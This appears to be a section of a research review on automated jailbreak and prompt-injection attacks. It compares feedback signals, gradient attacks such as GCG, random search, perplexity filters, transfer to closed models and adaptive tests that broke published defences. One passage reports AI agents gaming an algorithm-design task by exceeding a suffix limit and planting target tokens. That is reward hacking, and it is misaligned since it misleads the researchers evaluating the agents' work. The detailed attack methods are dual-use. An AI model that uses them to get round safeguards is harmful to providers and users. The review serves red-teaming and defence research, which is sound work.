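An attacker trained by reinforcement learning also receives feedback before the attack, as a training reward. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to attack models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At each of up to five turns, the network picks one of 17 ways to revise the current prompt, such as shortening it, and a language model makes the revision.

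The ablation changed only the reward and kept the same network, 17 options, training budget and target, Qwen3-8B. Another test used a version that chose its revisions at random.

| Reward in training | Success rate | Average turns to a success |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 64% | 4.53 |
| 1 for a success, 0 otherwise | 82% | 3.10 |
| A GPT-4 judge's score from 0 to 10 | 88% | 2.45 |
| A score based on attention | 96% | 1.71 |

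Attention is the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it produces a new one. Lin and colleagues average the target's attention over all its layers and attention heads. They then calculate what share of the answer's attention to the prompt falls on harmful words, and do the same for its attention to the reasoning. In 100 attempts they labelled by hand, the 42 successes tended to have a low share in the prompt and a high share in the reasoning. The researchers fitted a straight line to separate successes from failures. The reward is an attempt's distance from that line, positive on the side of the successes.

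Calculating this reward requires access to the target's internals while it runs, which in practice means having its weights, but it doesn't require gradients. The access is needed only in training, because the finished network chooses its next revision from the current prompt, the turn number, its previous choice and a flag for whether the attack has ended. It receives neither the target's attention nor its reply. All the trained versions therefore had the same feedback when they were tested, and the differences between them come from what they learned in training.

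This also means that an attacker could train on an open model and then attack a closed one. Prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B succeeded 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the ablation covers only Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show whether the attention reward produced better prompts for the closed models than a plain judge's score would have.

GPT-4 supplied the judge's score and also decided which attacks had succeeded, which should have favoured the version trained on that score. The attention reward still did better, but it drew on 100 hand-labelled attempts that the other rewards didn't use. The success rates in the paper are consistent with a test set of 150 requests. If that is the size, the gap between the binary reward and the judge's score is nine requests, which could be due to chance. The 14-point gap between the binary and attention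 rewards is too large for chance to explain, although a second training run might have given a somewhat different figure.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes another clean ablation. One agent tries to jailbreak another by sending it messages, and the environment checks whether it has succeeded. The attacker's reward included partial credit from a judge that played no part in that check. Setting the partial credit to zero lowered the success rate from 67.0% to 58.5%, and the share of tasks solved within ten tries from 80.4% to 63.6%. Both versions improved quickly at first, but the one without partial credit levelled off earlier and lower.

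The judge in that experiment graded how coherent the attacker's message was as a strategy, regardless of whether the attack worked, so its score contained little or no evidence about the target. The benefit presumably came from the judge's general knowledge of what a good attack looks like. Kaneko and Baldwin's theory does not account for this kind of help, because it measures feedback by how much it reveals about the target.

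Partial credit should matter most when full successes are rare, since a pass-or-fail reward is then nearly always zero. *Learning to Inject* makes this argument and has some evidence for it. On the easier of two targets, removing the model that supplied partial credit lowered the score by only 2.5 points. On the harder one, a stripped-down version scored 19.2 points lower, but it also lacked reinforcement learning, so the drop can't be attributed to partial credit alone. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also compares versions that differ in both training method and feedback. Its attack generator started at 28.0% and reached 41.8% after learning from how far each attack had led an agent along a harmful path. A version trained to imitate successful examples ended at 26.7%.

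Limbach and colleagues provide more direct evidence of the shortage of successes to learn from. Their attacker trains on pairs of prompts, one with a high score from a judge and one with a low score. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an attack counts as a success above 0.8, but a prompt that scores 0.35 can serve as the good example in a pair. In one experiment, they sampled 2,048 prompts and checked whether enough reached a given minimum score to fill a small training set. One target was a version of Llama 3 8B hardened with "circuit breakers", a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. For this target, they could fill the set for all ten requests at a minimum of 0.3, but for only one request at 0.6. For the undefended Qwen2.5-7B, they could fill it for eight requests at 0.6.

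An attacker trained on pass-or-fail feedback would thus have had almost nothing to learn from on the hardened model. Limbach and colleagues chose a judge with a continuous scale for this reason, though they didn't train a second attacker with a binary judge to measure the difference. In another test, an attacker trained on the open model Qwen2.5-32B broke GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, on 92.5% of requests, while an attacker trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself broke it on 85.0%. They suspect that the first attacker learned more because it earned rewards more often on the easier model. The test used 40 requests, however, so the difference is three requests.

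### Steering by the target's probabilities

In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) replaced the judge's score with a loss, the negative log-probability that the target's reply opens with a chosen sentence of agreement. Token-level gradient attacks lower the same kind of loss by swapping tokens. Their method needs only the log-probabilities and produces prompts in ordinary prose.

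In each round, the attacker model writes 16 prompts from a set of instructions, and the program ranks the prompts by loss. A second model explains why the better prompts are better, and a third uses that explanation to rewrite the instructions. The program produces eight new sets of instructions this way and continues with whichever set, old or new, has produced the prompt with the lowest loss.

The second model sees the prompts ranked by loss but doesn't see the losses themselves. In early trials, Sabbaghi and colleagues showed the prompts in random order with their losses attached, and weaker models struggled to sort them. These models found a ranking more useful than the exact losses.

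To test whether the ranking mattered, the researchers took ten requests on which the method had needed more than one round to succeed against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. They reran the attack, reversing or shuffling the ranking every time the second model saw it. The attack succeeded on five requests with the reversed ranking and four with the shuffled one. Everything else was the same, including the use of the loss to choose which instructions to continue with, so the test isolates the effect of the written explanations.

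The ten requests were chosen because the correct order had worked on them, so that condition was guaranteed a perfect score. The attacker's prompts are partly random, so a second run with the correct order might also have failed on a few. The drop from ten to four or five therefore probably overstates the effect of changing the order, but it is still some evidence that the explanations need a correct ranking to be useful.

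The comparison with PAIR and TAP is less controlled. On 50 requests, the new method succeeded 88% of the time against the ordinary Llama 3 8B, compared with 76% for TAP and 66% for PAIR. Against the circuit-breaker version, the figures were 44%, 32% and 22%, respectively. All three used the same attacker model, and the researchers checked the successes by hand. But the new method used a different search, sampled up to 240 full replies from the target for each request, and ran the target nearly 2,000 additional times to calculate losses.

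When Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR from 3 rounds to 15 against Llama 2 7B, only two of its successes, or 11%, came after the third round. Their own method found 37% of its successes after the third round. They report that PAIR's attacker tends to drift from the original goal after a few refusals. The loss may have kept their method on course by showing which refused prompts came closest to succeeding. The different search may also have helped.

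### A judge that explains what is missing

Tan and colleagues tried to improve on PAIR's single score. Their method, JSB, uses an evaluation model called Jev, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Jev rates how the target handled the request, such as whether it refused, complied or answered a harmless version, and how relevant, specific and complete the reply was. Instead of these separate ratings, the attacker model gets the target's reply, a score from 1 to 10, a sentence about the main weakness, and an instruction to follow one of six strategies. Two of the strategies ask for more specific or more complete answers, and the other four are different ways of getting past a refusal.

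JSB and TAP used the same attacker model and the same budget. With 10 queries, JSB succeeded on 84.4% of the AdvBench requests across the five open models, 11.8 points more than TAP. On a second set of requests, JSB succeeded on 95.2% and TAP on 87.0%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant of three closed models, JSB reached 19% and TAP 15%. Two evaluators judged the results, and neither method used them in its search.

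The search also differed. JSB runs six conversations in parallel, starts them with different strategies, switches strategy when one stops making progress, and restarts stuck conversations from the best point found so far. Tan and colleagues varied the stopping threshold, the attacker model and the number of queries, but they didn't test JSB with a plain score instead of Jev's assessment, or without the sentence about weaknesses. The 11.8 points are the combined effect of all the changes, and TAP beat PAIR by more than that with the same judge.

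Much of the advantage seems to have other causes, because after five queries JSB was already 12 to 14 points ahead of the best competitor on three of the open models. If its six conversations take turns, the first five queries are all opening attempts, written before the attacker has received any feedback. The lead could come from the varied opening strategies or from how the researchers chose which reply to evaluate. When a search reached its budget without passing its threshold, the reply that its own judge had rated highest went to the final check. A better judge would then raise the success rate by picking a better reply from the same set, even if it had not improved the attacks.

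JSB's lead over the best older method grew from 10 points with Mixtral as the attacker to 41 with Vicuna. The lead of Sabbaghi and colleagues' method on Llama 3 8B grew similarly, from 12 points to 44, with the same change of attacker. A plausible explanation is that a strong attacker can work out from a refusal what to change, while a weak one may need a second model to tell it. However, both methods changed more than the feedback, so these results can't confirm that explanation. If it is right, elaborate comments will help the strongest current models less than they helped Vicuna, which dates from 2023.

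*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) uses an even more elaborate reward, which adds bonuses for early success, improvement and variety to a judge's score. Its ablations keep the reward unchanged and remove other parts of the attack. Giving the attacker a memory of earlier successful attacks raised its success rate on GPT-4o mini from 23.1% to 61.5%. No reward in the experiments above had as large an effect, though the memory slightly lowered the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash. TRAP beat PAIR and TAP on six of seven targets, but the methods used different numbers of queries, and the evaluator that decided success also supplied the reward. When the researchers rescored the replies from two targets with nine judging procedures, no method came first under all of them.

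### Size, speed and stronger targets

The table grades the main comparisons on the four conditions.

| Comparison | Attacker | Target | Budget | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *CoER*: feedback removed | Same | Same | Same | Code |
| *David vs. Goliath*: partial credit removed | Same apart from the reward | Same | Same | Verified by the environment |
| Lin and colleagues: three rewards | Same apart from the reward | Same | Same | GPT-4, also the source of one reward |
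| Sabbaghi and colleagues: ranking scrambled | Same | Same | Same | Separate judge and a check by hand |
| Tan and colleagues: JSB against TAP | Different search and instructions | Same | Same | Two separate evaluators |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues: their method against TAP | Different search | Same | Unequal | Separate judge and a check by hand |
| Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh: TRAP against TAP | Different search and memory | Same | Unequal | The evaluator that supplied the reward |

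The first three rows give the best estimates of how much feedback matters. Richer or more accurate feedback raised the success rate by about 2 to 14 percentage points, though gains at the low end could be due to chance. These gains are useful, but changing the attacker model or search method can easily produce larger ones. They also look modest beside the roughly tenfold drop in queries that Kaneko and Baldwin found when attackers could see logits.

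The difference in budgets explains part of that contrast. Suppose better feedback doubles an attacker's chance of success on each query from 10% to 20%. With a budget of five queries, its overall success rate rises from 41% to 67%. With 50 queries, the success rate was already above 99%, so the main benefit is speed, as the average number of queries needed falls from ten to five. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, which allowed up to five turns per attack, the attention reward both raised success from 82% to 96% and cut the average number of turns by 45%.

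Better feedback can also raise the level at which an attacker stops improving. Without partial credit, the attacker in *David vs. Goliath* levelled off at a lower level, so more training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. PAIR's two successes in 12 extra rounds fit this pattern, though the reservation about its search still applies. Testers can't always make up for poor feedback by giving the attacker more training or more rounds.

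There is no good evidence that the effect shrinks on stronger targets. JSB beat TAP by 11.8 points on the open models and by 4 on Claude Haiku 5.5, but 4 points is only four requests out of 100, and the lead was slightly larger on Claude relative to TAP's success rate. Sabbaghi and colleagues' method beat TAP by 12 points on both the ordinary Llama 3 8B and its hardened version, a larger proportional gain on the hardened one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of feedback. The ablations that do, by Zhang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Sabbaghi and colleagues, each used a single open model with eight or nine billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

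The training results suggest that partial credit becomes more valuable as successes become rarer, but only if some attempts earn it. In the tests by Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, every method scored zero on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, even those guided by a 10-point score. If a target refuses every attempt similarly, a judge that reads only the replies has little to rank. The target's probabilities may still differ between refused prompts, so on the most resistant targets the useful distinction may be whether feedback comes from the text or from inside the model.

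## Experiments with gradients and token probabilities on open models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its gradients and read the token probabilities behind its refusals, and since 2023 researchers have built attacks that use this information. The attacks often succeed, but many of the inputs they produce are nonsense strings that no user would type, so it isn't clear what their success implies about the model in ordinary use.

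### How a gradient attack works

The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, usually of 20 tokens. Like the method of Sabbaghi and colleagues, GCG tries to make the reply open with a chosen sentence of agreement. It looks for the suffix that minimises this loss:

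*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(opening | *x*)

Here *x* is the whole input, and *p* is the probability that the target begins its reply with exactly that text. For the homework tutor that must never give answers, the text might be "Sure, here is the answer to question 3". The attacker expects a model that has started to comply to continue.

In each round, GCG computes the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one. GCG shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position and draws 512 single-token swaps from the shortlists at random. The estimates are often wrong because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore runs the model on all 512 candidates and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Over the usual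 500 rounds, it tests 256,000 candidates for a single suffix, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin stopped their attacks at 2,000 queries.

An older method, AutoPrompt, uses the same gradient as GCG but picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on the open model Vicuna and got it to produce a chosen string in 88 of 100 cases with GCG and in 25 with AutoPrompt. The difference came from how the methods used the feedback, which was the same for both.

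The suffixes read as nonsense because the loss doesn't reward readability. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different 20-token suffixes. If ordinary prose leaves about 50 plausible choices for each token, only about 10^34 of those suffixes read as prose. A search that ranks tokens only by their effect on the loss will almost certainly produce an unreadable suffix.

### A likely opening and a harmless reply

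Zou and colleagues already knew that the loss could improve without the model producing anything harmful. If the target opening is only the word "Sure", a suffix can elicit it with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. They therefore made the target opening repeat the request.

Using a longer opening reduces the mismatch between the opening's probability and the harmfulness of the full reply, but doesn't eliminate it. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a GCG suffix that raised the probability of the chosen opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. The loss GCG uses is 0.51 at 60% and can't go below zero, so by that measure the attack was almost finished.

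The chance of a harmful reply has two parts:

*P*(harm) = *P*(opening) × *P*(harm | opening) + *P*(other opening) × *P*(harm | other opening)

GCG optimizes only *P*(opening). If the model has learned to refuse after agreeing, *P*(harm | opening) is close to zero and raising *P*(opening) doesn't help. Its objective also doesn't count harmful replies that start differently. For example, Geisler and colleagues found models that refused in their first sentences and then answered.

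### Scoring whole replies

Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with complete replies. Each round, their method collects up to four: a ready-made seed (normally the old affirmative opening), a random reply, the target's most likely reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. A judge scores each from 0 to 1. The method weights each reply by its score minus the average score of the others, then raises the probability of replies with positive weights and lowers the probability of those with negative weights. With scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first reply gets a weight of 0.8 and the others get −0.27 each. The method uses the weighted sum over the replies, instead of the old loss, to compute the gradient and to choose between candidate swaps.

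On 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, the change raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%, on Gemma 1.1 7B from 63% to 87%, and on Llama 2 7B from 32% to 56%. On Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the seeds were harmful replies from earlier attacks on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, though that figure covers only requests where those attacks had succeeded.

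The same judge guided the GCG search and decided which attacks had succeeded, so some of the gain could come from replies that exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem that researchers auditing judges have since studied. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments with a second gradient attack, projected gradient descent, one judge guided the search and a different one measured success. The success rate still rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but only from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. Better objectives seem to help, but perhaps by less than the GCG figures suggest.

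Geisler and colleagues followed one attack round by round. The opening that ordinary GCG optimizes for became more likely at first, then less likely once the target's most likely reply was harmful. From then on, ordinary GCG's score would have worsened as the attack improved.

They also tested how much the gradient contributes. On Llama 3 8B, they proposed token swaps at random and used the new objective only to choose among them. This beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Random swaps did worse than gradient-guided ones when both used the same selection rule, so the gradient does carry some information. But for an attacker that can test 512 candidates per round, a better objective helped more than exact gradients of a poor one.

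### Search without gradients

A 2024 attack by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues already worked without gradients. It places the request in a long hand-written template, adds a suffix, changes suffix tokens at random, and keeps a change if it raises the log-probability that the model's reply opens affirmatively. The attack needs token probabilities but not weights, so it could work through any service that returns enough of those probabilities. Some providers limit them or don't return them at all.

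*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared this random search with GCG on ten open models, all with a safety-minded system prompt. Random search succeeded on 89% of requests on average and GCG on 28%. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 95% and 9%. These results show that an attacker can do very well without gradients. But GCG started from the bare request, so the template probably accounts for much of the difference, and the comparison can't show that log-probabilities are better feedback than gradients.

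In *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025), random search succeeded on 91% of requests against Llama 3 8B but on none against its circuit-breaker version or OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. GCG also had no successes against those two models.

### Feedback from internal states

LatentBreak, an attack by Mura and colleagues, uses a model's internal representations instead of gradients or output probabilities. A representation is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model produces from a prompt. Mura and colleagues averaged the representations of 128 harmless prompts at one layer. Their attack then goes through a harmful request word by word, tries up to 20 synonyms for each, and keeps a synonym if it moves the request's representation closer to the harmless average. The easiest way to move closer is to make the request harmless, so a second model must confirm that each rewording preserves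 the original intent.

To isolate the effect of the signal, Mura and colleagues built a version that accepts a synonym if it makes an affirmative opening more likely. They kept the same source of synonyms, check on intent, limit of 30 passes and final judge, and ran both versions on 50 harmful requests.

| Target | No attack | Guided by the opening's probability | Guided by internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
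| Gemma 7B | 6% | 8% | 54% |
| Qwen 7B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| Vicuna 13B | 24% | 30% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 16% |

These effects are far larger than those in the ablations with written feedback and training rewards, and the comparison is nearly as well controlled. However, Mura and colleagues chose the layer for each model by testing every layer on 50 requests from the same benchmark, possibly the same 50 used in the comparison, and the version guided by probabilities had no equivalent tuning. The tuning can't explain the whole difference, because LatentBreak did about as well or better on 159 HarmBench requests, with 60% on Gemma 7B and 28% on Llama 3 8B.

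The result may also depend on the kind of edit. Replacing one word with a synonym hardly changes the chance that a model opens with a particular sentence, but it may noticeably shift the model's internal estimate of whether the request is harmful. GCG and random search can use any token, and the opening's probability is more useful feedback for them.

### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

A loss takes little compute to calculate and changes with every small edit, so it is suitable feedback for programs that improve attack algorithms as well as for those that improve attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents, such as Claude Opus 4.6, that improve the algorithms. An agent starts with the code and results of more than 30 published methods. In each of about 100 rounds, it writes a new algorithm, runs it on a computing cluster and reads the average loss.

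One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Claude developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. On 40 others, the best algorithm from one run got 80% past the classifier and the best from an independent second run got 75%, compared with 48% for the strongest published method. Ranking the methods by their loss on the training request would have put them in the wrong order. The published methods reached losses of 0.01 to 0.03 on that request, compared with 0.13 and 0.30 for Claude's algorithms, but their losses on the other requests were several times higher than those of Claude's algorithms.

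In another experiment, the agents developed algorithms for a task with no harmful content, forcing small open models to output ten random tokens. The researchers then ran the algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections. The best algorithms made it output the attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best published method succeeded in 82% of cases, even after an automated search had tuned its settings.

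Only the algorithm transferred in that experiment. Each attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B was a new search using that model's gradients, so an outsider without its weights could not have repeated it. The task also avoided the main weakness of GCG's loss, because the attacker wanted the model to output one fixed word and optimised the probability of that word directly. Likewise, the attacker targeting the classifier wanted a particular verdict and optimised its probability. A better optimiser helps most in such cases, and would help less with a jailbreak, where the model can produce the chosen opening and then refuse.

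The agents also learned to cheat. Late in one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit and tried many random seeds. This lowered the training loss but didn't help on new requests, so the researchers caught it by testing on new examples. GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix had room for the ten target tokens and put them in at the start. That trick also worked on new random targets, where GPT-5.5 had the lowest loss of any agent, so new examples of the same task didn't expose it. The researchers needed a different task to show that the trick had not produced a better attack. On Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the tuned published methods.

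### Fluency as a measure of realism

Perplexity is one way to measure whether an attack looks like something a person would write, because gibberish has far higher perplexity than prose. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model gives to each token. A perplexity of 20 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

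Mura and colleagues built a filter that computes the perplexity of every ten-token stretch of a prompt and blocks the prompt if any stretch's perplexity is too high. They set the threshold so that it blocked 0.5% of harmless prompts. With the filter in place, GCG's success rate fell to zero on all 13 models in the study, and random search succeeded at most 3% of the time. LatentBreak's success rate fell by no more than about 8 points on any model. A cruder filter that averaged perplexity over the whole prompt missed random search completely, because some 500 tokens of fluent template kept the average low despite the 25 strange ones.

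But GCG and random search had not been adapted to the filter. Boreiko and colleagues adapted both attacks to a filter that counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. The adapted attacks consider only swaps that pass the filter. Random search's average success rate fell from 89% to 82%, and GCG's from 28% to 24%. Both still beat PAIR, which writes ordinary prose and succeeded on 13% of requests.

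The threshold in this second study is loose. It lets through 99.9% of ordinary text and allows a perplexity of up to 38,276, which is higher than the 32,000 of a uniform guess over Llama 2's vocabulary. Text that passes can still look very odd to a reader. The two studies don't settle how well an adapted search would do against a filter as strict as the one Mura and colleagues used.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of readability. The stricter filter cut TAP's success rate on Qwen 7B from 70% to 20%, even though TAP's prompts are prose. These prompts are more than five times as long as the original requests, so they are more likely to contain at least one surprising phrase.

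### Attackers trained to write plausible prompts

Another approach is to use an attacker that writes plausible prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains language models, called investigators, to write prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. A trained language model already tends to produce readable text, and a penalty for drifting too far from its original style can keep its prompts readable.

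Transluce, a non-profit research lab, extended this work to rare behaviours. Its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes investigators that write realistic natural-language prompts for open-weight models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, one of the researchers explains that rewards for such behaviours were sparse. To address this, Transluce uses a measure called the propensity bound. It collects replies from a second model that shows the behaviour readily, has a judge score them, and adjusts the score according to how much less likely the real target was to produce the same replies. This gives a lower bound on the target's tendency to show the behaviour, and means that two prompts the target refuses every time can earn different rewards.

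*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with a plain score from a judge. It also tests a third method, which uses access to the weights to change the target instead of the feedback. Training starts on a version of the target that rarely refuses. Each time the attacker does well enough, the researchers restore some of the target's tendency to refuse, until the attacker faces the original model. The attacker gets only the judge's score throughout.

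The table shows the average share of prompts that worked on the original targets. For the first two rows, the researchers trained a separate attacker for each of four behaviours that had resisted thousands of earlier attempts. For the last two, they trained one attacker on eight behaviours and tested it on 39 others.

| Target and training | Judge's score | Propensity bound | Gradually harder targets |
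|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, one behaviour | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b, one behaviour | 4% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight behaviours | 7% | 60% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b, eight behaviours | 56% | 63% | 54% |

The propensity bound nearly always failed on single hard behaviours, even though it gave the attacker a signal where the judge's score gave almost none. Often the attacker model itself refused to write attacks. In one such case, Burzyński and colleagues first trained those refusals away, but only one run in three found a working prompt. When the attacker had eight behaviours to practise on, the propensity bound did better than the judge's score on both targets. Probabilities from inside the target can help an attacker that rarely succeeds, but they don't guarantee progress.

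Most of the improvement on gpt-oss-120b came from practice on eight behaviours. The easier ones gave early successes, and an attacker that saw only a judge's score then reached 56%. The zeros that Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh recorded on that model were therefore a poor guide to what text-only feedback can achieve. The figures from Burzyński and colleagues also have a weakness, because gpt-oss-120b was the judge in both training and the final test.

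A readable prompt may still be one that nobody would send. How often a failure occurs in ordinary use depends on how often people write such prompts and how often the target then misbehaves. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a certain kind of prompt and the target fails on 1% of them, the failure occurs once in ten million conversations. *WeirdChat* (2026), a public catalogue by Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues at Transluce, measures how often the target misbehaves. It covers more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each in response to a single user message. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many replies for each pattern and found that the behaviour appeared in anywhere from 1% to nearly all of them. Measuring how often people write such prompts would require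 data on real users' messages.

One search had access to the models' internals, and another generated and tested prompts in bulk without it. Both kinds of search can exploit a judge with loosely written rules. An early judge for self-harm advice wrongly counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as such advice, and people had to review the searches' results and correct the rules over several rounds.

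### Transfer to other models

Attackers who can't see inside a closed model can still optimise an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues trained attack suffixes on several open models at once. The suffixes succeeded in up to 84% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM 2, and 2.1% against Claude. Zou and colleagues suspected that the rates were high on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

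A later paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they did not transfer reliably. Models trained on people's preferences between replies were extremely hard to break, even with suffixes optimised on those same models. Models trained only to imitate good replies often refused harmful requests but broke easily under attack. A suffix found on one of these models usually worked on new kinds of harmful request, so it had exposed a general weakness in that model even when it didn't transfer to others.

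*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes transferred more easily to requests for which the model's internal states pointed less strongly in a direction associated with refusal. Similarity in meaning between requests predicted little. A high transfer rate may therefore partly result from choosing requests that the model was only weakly inclined to refuse.

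Attackers can also alter a model's internal states directly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that such attacks fail to transfer to other models where attacks on the input succeed. This makes sense if each model encodes information in its own way, since text is the one format they all accept. LatentBreak reads internal states but produces text, so its prompts might transfer, though Mura and colleagues didn't test this. The prompts that Lin and colleagues found with their attention-based reward did transfer to closed models, so an attack found using a model's internals can work on models whose internals the attacker can't access.

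### What an unreadable attack is evidence of

An unreadable suffix may be an artefact of the access that produced it. A search that tests 256,000 candidates with exact feedback may simply have found a string that happens to disrupt one particular set of weights. That string may fail on other models, a filter may catch it, and no user will type it by accident. The suffix may instead prove a real flaw, because it makes the model give the harmful answer. If one input does this, others may too, and some of them may be readable.

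The experiments with fluency limits support the second reading, though how strongly depends on the model. Random search on Llama 2 7B relied heavily on pairs of tokens that never occur in ordinary text, and its success rate fell from 82% to 63% when Boreiko and colleagues ruled these out. On Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 97% to 96%. Most of the attacks on that model did not depend on such pairs, though the ones that met the limit were not necessarily readable.

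LatentBreak is a stricter test because its prompts are plain sentences. On Llama 3 8B it succeeded on 28% of requests, against 91% for random search, which used a template and a gibberish suffix. Readable attacks on that model do exist, but changing synonyms failed on most of the requests that gibberish broke. A less restricted search for readable prompts might close some of the gap.

The opposite inference, that a model is safe because gradient attacks on it failed, is much worse. R2D2 is an open model trained against automatically generated attacks. Mura and colleagues report that GCG never succeeded against it. PAIR and TAP, which use only the target's replies and a judge's scores, succeeded on 57% and 79% of requests. A developer who had tested R2D2 only with GCG, which uses the most detailed feedback available, would have missed attacks that anyone with an ordinary account could find.

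Readability also matters less in some settings. Outsiders have the same access to an open-weight model as its testers, so they can run the same search and use whatever it finds. In a prompt injection, the text may sit in a CV or web page that only a machine reads, and gibberish is enough if no filter catches it. For a closed chatbot, a suffix found with gradients on another model is a threat only if it also works on the chatbot.

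## Stress tests of published defences

R2D2 withstood gradient attacks but failed against attacks that used only its replies. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions reported a similar problem with 12 published defences. Most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero when their creators tested them with fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose attacks that used little computing power. The group adapted its attacks to each defence, used far more computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

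Three of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an automatically optimised prompt meant to block jailbreaks. Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model, the first to resist jailbreaks and the other two to resist prompt injections. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that try to detect attacks. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

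### What each attacker saw

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks they thought most likely to work, so no attacker faced all 12.

| Attacker | Defences it faced | What it saw after an attempt | What else it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | RPO | The loss on a chosen reply, and its gradient | The model's weights |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | The target's reply and a score based mainly on token probabilities | The methods section of the paper on the defence |
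| Evolutionary search | The other eight | The target's text, with a critic's comments and score from 1 to 10; for filters, also the detector's verdict and confidence | The attacker's goal and the tool calls that would achieve it |
| Humans | The same eight | The agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened, and an automatic verdict | The user's task and the attacker's goal, but not the name of the model or the defence |

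The attacker received privileged feedback when tested against Data Sentinel. This defence asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as safe if the model repeats the key. The attacker's score partly depended on how likely the detector was to repeat the key. An outsider could get similar feedback only by running a copy of the detector with their own key.

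### Choosing the search signal

In the agent tests, Nasr and colleagues relied on the target's text and a critic to guide the search, because knowing only whether an attack succeeded would have left it close to guessing. They also found log-probabilities unhelpful, though they give no figures.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new attempts in each round. The program kept the best attempts of different lengths and styles so that the search wouldn't settle on one idea too soon. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm and doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

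Their reinforcement-learning attacks did use log-probabilities, in the form of perplexity. The StruQ attacker, for example, had to make the model print a particular phrase, so the probability of that phrase closely tracked success. An attack on an agent has to produce an exact tool call, and the probability of any one sentence is a weaker guide to whether the agent will make that call. The agents that Hofer and colleagues attacked could say they would take an action and then not take it.

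Ordinary code can give partial credit for tool calls in place of a language model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used code that gives an attempt 0.4 if the target calls the right tool, and up to 0.6 more for the right arguments. This avoids the risk that a language-model critic might mistake a sign of suspicion for progress. But every attempt that doesn't trigger the tool scores zero, so the attackers also saw what the target did.

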